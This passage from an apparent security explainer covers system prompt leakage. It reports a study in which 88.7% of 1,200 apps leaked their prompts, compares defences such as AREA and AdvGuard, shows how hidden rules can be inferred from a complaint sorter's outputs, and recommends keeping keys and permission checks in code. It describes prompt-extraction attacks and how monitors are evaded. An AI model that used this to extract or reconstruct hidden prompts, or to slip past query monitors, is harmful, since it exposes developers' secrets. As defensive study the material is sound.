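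The tester can try many more complaints without using up the rate limit, since the comparable model is available for thousands of runs. Suppose that model, given the rebuilt prompt, would suggest a voucher for one complaint in 2,000. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 6,000 complaints for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such suggestion. The complaint that produced it would then be worth submitting to the sorter. Suppose the comparable model suggested a voucher for that complaint in 60% of runs, and the sorter suggested none in ten. If there were no wider ban and the two models behaved alike, the chance of that result would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

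If the search turns up nothing, testing outputs on these two models probably won't reveal the rule, and the tester would have to see the prompt itself. The rule could still matter if the retailer moved the sorter to a model that readily offers vouchers, because the rebuilt prompt would allow vouchers that the hidden prompt forbids.

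## What developers can and cannot keep hidden

The sorter's wider ban on compensation stayed hidden because the sorter's ordinary outputs didn't depend on it. A tester would learn of the ban at once if the application printed its prompt. Most applications on the large commercial platforms seem to print at least part of their prompts in response to queries that anyone can find online.

### The study of 1,200 applications

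The best evidence on how common this is comes from Yang and colleagues. Taking account of popularity, function and category, they chose 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent builders of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They then sent each application adversarial queries from public security collections.

Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) leaked. Across the six platforms, the number ranged from 162 to 187 out of 200 (81.0% to 93.5%). The platforms appear in the results only as A to F, so a developer can't use the figures to choose between them.

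The researchers contacted 368 developers but don't report how many confirmed the text. If each developer had one application, at least 696 of the 1,064 cases rely on the weaker standard of consistent text in seven of ten repeats. The count also doesn't separate whole prompts from fragments. So 88.7% is probably too high an estimate of the share of applications that disclose a complete and genuine prompt. But the queries were ready-made, and an attacker who adapted them to each application might have extracted more.

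People also build these applications on a platform's own tools, and they are mostly assistants that reply in free text. The sorter can show only a summary, a category and a number, which leaves less room to print a prompt, so we can infer little about it from the rate.

Every leaked prompt revealed what the application was for and the rules it followed. Some also contained workflow details, such as tool names and parameters (5.1%), or private documents from the application's knowledge base (4.7%). A few (0.8%) contained a platform's rules for resisting attacks, which would help an attacker get around them. Only about 17 applications (1.6%) leaked access secrets, but a single working key can do more damage than many copied prompts.

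All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but they had not yet told the researchers what they would do about the problem when the study was written up. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could get their prompts, and some removed personal details or revoked exposed keys. The developer of the travel planner invalidated its mapping key.

### What the 52% figure can show

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. This figure alone isn't enough to judge whether such instructions work, because the researchers could read only the prompts that leaked. Nobody knows how many of the other 136 applications had the same instruction.

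About 553 of the applications that leaked their prompts had the instruction and 511 didn't. If all 136 applications that kept their prompts hidden also had it, the leak rate was 80% (553/689) with the instruction and 100% without it. If none of them had it, the rate was 100% with the instruction and 79% (511/647) without it. The instruction may therefore have helped noticeably or not at all, but at least 80% of the applications that had it leaked anyway.

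An instruction could also block most queries without improving these figures, because an application counts as leaking if even one query succeeds. Tests that measure how much text is extracted are better at detecting partial protection. In the JustAsk study, for example, a plain instruction of this kind reduced the quality of extractions by 6%.

### Written instructions and output checks

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, to compare defences under the same conditions. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 adversarial queries for each of three small open models, and about 5,000 ordinary queries. GPT-4.1 scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed, from 1 to 10. It also scored how well the defended application did its job and how closely its outputs matched those of the undefended one.

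The ranges below cover the three models, except that PromptObfuscation ran on only two.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of answers (higher is better) | Match with undefended outputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written instruction not to reveal the prompt | 4.73–6.14 | 6.64–7.64 | 6.61–7.32 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's text | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 | 6.59–7.27 |
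| PromptKeeper | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 | 4.73–5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 | 4.49–5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 | 5.03–5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40–2.06 | 6.27–7.13 | 6.31–6.87 |

The other four changes to the text were scattering irrelevant words around the prompt, putting a long meaningless passage before it, adding a decoy prompt for attackers to find, and forbidding long quotations. None worked well, and Yang and colleagues think this is because developers designed them to stop older, cruder attacks.

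The results don't include an application without any defence, so they cannot show how much leakage a written instruction prevents. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) include this baseline in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They tested two automated attacks on four small models and counted how often the recovered text contained the full prompt. Protective instructions before and after the user's input lowered this rate most for an attack on GPT-2, from 90% to 37%. On Qwen2.5, a much newer model, the same defence lowered it only from 97% to 91% for one attack and from 98% to 95% for the other.

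*Output detection* checks the model's response before the user sees it. The simplest version removes any text that overlaps with the prompt. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, this lowered the rate of full disclosure to between 9% and 33%. The recovered text was often still fairly close to the prompt in meaning, because such a filter can miss paraphrases.

PromptKeeper instead uses a statistical test to check whether the model's likelihood of producing an output falls outside the usual range for harmless outputs. If it does, the application generates a new output using a dummy prompt. Harmless outputs from an open-ended application vary widely in likelihood, so the test raises many false alarms. After each false alarm, an ordinary user gets an answer written without the developer's real instructions, which helps explain the low quality scores.

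The two studies differ on how well PromptKeeper works. Yang and colleagues found substantial leakage on one of their three models, while Nayan and colleagues found full disclosure in at most 3% of cases. The attacks, models, prompts and measures all differed, and each team was promoting its own defence. Nayan and colleagues don't report PromptKeeper's effect on ordinary answers, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that it makes such answers worse.

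### Prompts replaced by learned vectors

A model converts each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, before processing it. A developer with access to this stage can give the model vectors that don't correspond to any words. PromptObfuscation replaces the whole system prompt with such vectors, training them until the model behaves much as it did with the original text. SysVec has the same aim but adds its vectors partway through the model's calculations. With either method, the original text is no longer in the model's input, so an attacker can't get the model to copy it.

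Replacing the prompt with vectors lowers the quality scores. The developer trains the vectors on example inputs, so a rule that none of the examples trigger may be lost. A tester who rebuilds a prompt from outputs faces the same problem. If a retailer trained the sorter's vectors only on complaints about late parcels, the replacement might lose the rule about lawyers. In the benchmark, the training examples for PromptObfuscation were general-knowledge questions, so a developer who used inputs from the real task might get better results.

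Yang and colleagues designed AREA to avoid this loss. It keeps the original prompt and a written instruction not to reveal it, then adds eight learned vectors directly after the instruction. The idea comes from their analysis of *attention*, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it generates the next one. In successful attacks, the model gave most weight to the attacker's query and little to the defensive instruction, starting with the first token of its answer.

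They explain this through the way models calculate attention. Each earlier token gets a score, and the model converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, which enlarges small differences. The total attention on the attacker's query (A), divided by the total on the defensive instruction (D), is roughly

(N_A × r_A) / (N_D × r_D) × e^(m_A − m_D),

where N is the number of tokens, r is the share of them with a score of at least zero, and m is the average of those scores.

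For texts of equal length, Yang and colleagues' measurements for Llama 3.1 give a ratio of (3.583/3.314) × e^(0.727 − 0.631), or about 1.2. The ratio is also about 1.2 for Llama 2, and about 1.6 for Mistral. These ratios are modest for what they call a dominant advantage. Their explanation could still be right, because the averages may include a few very high scores, which the exponential function would strongly amplify.

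AREA trains its vectors with three aims:

- more attention to the defensive instruction at the start of each answer
- a fixed refusal in response to adversarial queries
- little change in the answers to ordinary queries

When the researchers removed AREA's three aims one at a time, leakage rose more without the refusal training than without the attention training, so attention is only part of why AREA works. Without the third aim, the model's answers became incoherent.

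On Llama 3.1, AREA lowered the leakage score from 6.14 with the written instruction alone to 1.40. The quality score fell from 7.64 to 7.13, which seems worth accepting for a developer with a valuable prompt. AREA also worked fairly well against attackers who knew about it. For four kinds of specially designed query, leakage scores were between 6.09 and 7.54 without a defence and at most 1.34 with AREA.

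A more demanding test generated up to 500 queries and kept the one whose output was most similar to the real prompt. Similarity of meaning then rose to about 0.67, where 1 is identical, mostly through paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't pick the best result this way without already having the prompt, but the test shows that AREA sometimes leaks a prompt's content even when it protects the wording.

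Few developers can use these methods on their own. The methods require access to the model's internal inputs or, for SysVec, its middle layers, so a retailer that calls a closed model through an ordinary API depends on the provider. Yang and colleagues did convert AREA's vectors into ordinary tokens for a trial with three agents, all running on one open model. Leakage fell and the agents worked about as well as before. PromptObfuscation did noticeably worse on the agent with many complex rules.

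### Monitoring a series of queries

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks at a user's queries instead of the model's outputs. An attacker often rephrases the same request many times, and the series can give the attacker away even if each query looks harmless. AdvGuard works in three stages:

1. A small classifier scores each new query and blocks it if it looks like a clear attempt at extraction.
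2. The software links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Once a linked group contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether the group is unusually large and closely related.
3. A second classifier examines the pattern of links in any group that stands out. If the pattern looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

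In streams where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. When the researchers placed it between an automated attacker and the model, full disclosure fell from 74–98% of cases to 1–9%. PromptKeeper and PromptObfuscation did about as well in the same test. AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs only the users' queries, so a developer can put it in front of a closed model. It added about 33 milliseconds per query.

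Real attacks are much rarer than one query in ten. Suppose one query in 1,000 is an attack, and AdvGuard catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 3.4% of the other queries. Out of a million queries, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag about 34,000, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about half of its alarms would be real, and its rate was lower than that in several tests. The developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on the application's own traffic before letting AdvGuard block anyone.

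AdvGuard doesn't connect queries from different accounts, and until a group reaches 30 queries, only the first classifier protects the prompt. That classifier alone caught at least 95% of attacks in one test but 69% in another. All the test queries were in English.

### What the defences do about ordinary outputs

Neither study tested these defences against someone who rebuilds a prompt from ordinary outputs. Yang and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of attack and set it aside. The design of these defences suggests that most would do very little to stop it.

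An instruction not to reveal the prompt doesn't change how the sorter rates a complaint about a kettle. Qian and colleagues cloned the baking assistant even though its prompt contained such an instruction. Output detection checks for text that reveals the prompt, and a card showing urgency 5 contains none. AREA's training penalises any change in the answers to ordinary queries. A tester relies on those answers as evidence, and more of them stay the same when the training works well.

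PromptObfuscation and SysVec would also leave that evidence in place if they reproduced the original behaviour perfectly. If they don't, the tester will infer the altered behaviour, which is what users get. A developer could hide the original rules this way only by no longer applying them consistently.

Monitoring for series of very similar queries could make inference harder, because matched pairs and exact repeats fit that pattern. But the tester's first twelve pairs came to 24 submissions, fewer than the 30 that AdvGuard needs before it examines a group. A longer test could reach 30, but a member of staff who pastes in complaints about late parcels all morning could too, and a system that blocked both would be useless to the retailer. Nayan and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to people who copy a model through its answers, but they haven't tested this.

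Rate limits and charges per query are simpler and apply to every method of inferring hidden instructions. They make the process slower or more expensive but don't prevent it.

### The argument for a limit on secrecy

These defences leave ordinary outputs open to inference for a general reason. Let P_S(y | u) be the probability that a user who submits input u sees output y when the hidden prompt is S. This probability accounts for everything the application's code does before and after the model call. We can compare S with another prompt, T, in the same application.

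Suppose that P_S and P_T are the same for every input and output. Each possible output from the tester's first input is then equally likely under either prompt, and the same holds for every later input, even if the tester chooses it in response to earlier outputs. The complete record of the test is therefore equally likely under S and T, so no black-box test can do better than guessing which prompt is in use. If the application remembers earlier messages, "input" has to mean the whole conversation so far.

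Now suppose that the prompts differ on some input the tester can submit. There must be some feature of the output, such as an urgency of 5, that appears with probability p under S and a different probability q under T. The tester submits that input n times and checks whether the observed share is closer to p or to q. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the chance of choosing the wrong prompt at no more than

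e^(−n(p − q)²/2).

About 6/(p − q)² submissions are enough to get this chance below 5%. That is 24 submissions if the probabilities differ by 0.5, 600 if they differ by 0.1, and 60,000 if they differ by 0.01. At 50 submissions a day, these would take less than a day, 12 days, and more than three years, respectively. The formula often overestimates the number needed.

Testers can therefore work out what an instruction does if it visibly changes behaviour, though this may take patience. The sorter's rule about lawyers is an easy case, because mentioning a lawyer for a harmless reason raises the chance of a 5 from about 10% to 95%. The staff who use the cards need that difference, so the retailer can't hide it from people who see the scores without making the rule useless to them.

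The argument has several assumptions, and each of them gives the developer some room:

- **The tester can submit as many inputs as needed.** Rate limits and fees make small differences too expensive to detect.
- **The application stays the same.** If the retailer edits the prompt every week, a test that takes a month will mix several versions.
- **The tester finds the right input.** If the sorter had a rule for complaints containing a random 12-character code, no realistic number of guesses would trigger it.
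- **The tester has thought of the right explanation.** The calculation compares two known candidates, but nobody gives the tester a list of candidates to compare.

Even a patient tester probably won't learn the reason for a rule. The outputs don't show why the retailer gives priority to complaints about lawyers. It might fear legal costs, or it might have promised a regulator to answer such complaints quickly. A rule that almost never triggers, such as the ban on vouchers, is also fairly likely to stay hidden.

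Two wordings of an instruction rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, so a tester who already had both wordings and the right model could eventually tell them apart. Working out an unknown wording from such tiny differences is unrealistic. But if an application can be made to print its prompt, one answer reveals the wording, even when another prompt would produce the same everyday behaviour. Defences against leaking remove the inputs that make this possible. They can protect the wording, the reasons for the instructions if the prompt states them, and rules that rarely apply, but not the effects that users see every day.

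### Whether to treat a prompt as a secret

According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and developers shouldn't use it as a security control. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the restrictions in a prompt by using the application, even if they never see the wording. The programmer and writer Simon Willison also thinks developers shouldn't treat their prompts as secrets.

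In the August 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and moved it from seventh to eighth place. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the entry covers any hidden operational context, not just the system prompt. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the category as context that an attacker can read back. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, also includes context that an attacker infers or reconstructs. Under that broader description, the tester's rebuilt prompt for the sorter could count as an exposure if it revealed something that helped an attacker. SecureFlag advises developers to assume that hidden context is discoverable.

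Researchers working on defences think secrecy is still worth some effort. Yang and colleagues point out that a leaked prompt lets a competitor clone the application. They describe AREA as reducing the risk but don't claim that it gives complete protection. Nayan and colleagues describe AdvGuard in the same way. Two of the platforms, Alibaba and Baidu, evidently see some value in secrecy too, since they treated the leaks as vulnerabilities.

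The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OWASP is mainly concerned with security, and a system isn't secure if its safety depends on keeping the prompt secret. The researchers are concerned partly with copying, where delay and expense matter. Rebuilding the sorter's prompt of about forty words took more than 300 submissions and a good deal of work, while a leak would have taken one submission. The difference is much larger for a prompt of several thousand words that a company has refined over a year. A company that might sue over copying has another reason to protect its prompt, because trade-secret law requires reasonable secrecy measures.

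How much effort a developer should put into protecting a prompt therefore depends on how much of the product's value is in it. A competitor could write something like the sorter's prompt in an afternoon, so the retailer shouldn't accept worse summaries to protect it. A written instruction takes almost no effort to add and may stop casual attempts. A company with a long and valuable prompt might reasonably pay for something like AREA, if its provider offers it, but should still plan for the prompt to leak.

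### What belongs outside the prompt

Planning for a leak mostly means keeping certain things out of the prompt, and credentials are the clearest example. The travel planner would have worked just as well if the key to the mapping service had been held by the software that runs its tools instead of being in the prompt.

Permission checks also belong in code. If a bank's assistant has the instruction "Show customers only their own accounts", an attacker who gets the model to ignore it may see another customer's balance. The attacker doesn't need to know that the instruction exists. The bank's software should identify the customer from the login and refuse to fetch any other account, whatever the model requests. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

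OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. It warns that attackers who learn the figure could get around the limit, but they can do this only if the prompt is what enforces it. If the payment system rejects anything above $5,000, the bank could publish the limit without weakening it.

The prompt is the right place for instructions that need judgement and do little harm when they fail, such as the tone of an answer or the approximate length of a summary. The sorter's "Never suggest compensation" is a borderline case. An occasional lapse is a nuisance if only staff read the summaries. But if the retailer sent them to customers, a promised voucher could be expensive, so a person or a system other than the model would have to check each summary first.

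### Rating a finding by the harm it enables

Alibaba and Baidu rated all the reported leaks medium severity. A single rating is convenient for a platform but too crude for a report on one application, because a prompt containing a working key poses a very different risk from one that says "be cheerful". A better rating starts from what somebody could newly do with the information.

Often the most serious flaw is elsewhere in the system, and the prompt only helps an attacker find it. In an example cited by Yang and colleagues, attackers could use the leaked prompt of the coding agent Windsurf to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and extract files containing sensitive settings. Hiding the prompt better would have made this attack harder to discover, but the developer would still have had to fix the tool.

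For the sorter and a few other invented applications, the ratings might look like this:

| Finding | What somebody could do | Severity | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt stops customers from seeing each other's records | Read private data, even without seeing the prompt | Critical | Check permissions in code |
| The prompt contains a working key to a paid service | Run up charges, and perhaps read stored data | High | Revoke the key, then keep the new one outside the prompt |
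| The prompt contains the developer's home address | Harass the developer | Medium | Remove the address |
| Mentioning a lawyer gives any complaint urgency 5 | Jump the queue, ahead of dangerous products | Medium | Limit the rule to real legal threats, and rank safety risks first |
| Summaries have a limit of about 40 words | Very little | None, unless the limit cuts out safety details | Nothing |

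A report should state the severity of a finding and the tester's confidence in it separately. The 40-word limit, for example, is close to certain, but that doesn't make it important. A tester who sees one card that seems to contain another customer's details should report it immediately as possibly critical, even if ten repeats fail to reproduce it.

A fix can also change a leak's severity rating. If the sorter's full prompt leaked today, the leak would be rated medium, because customers could learn the rule about lawyers from it. If the retailer changed the rule so that mentioning a lawyer no longer moved a message about a kettle to the top of the queue, the same leak would be rated low, because it would mainly expose about forty words that a competitor could have written itself.
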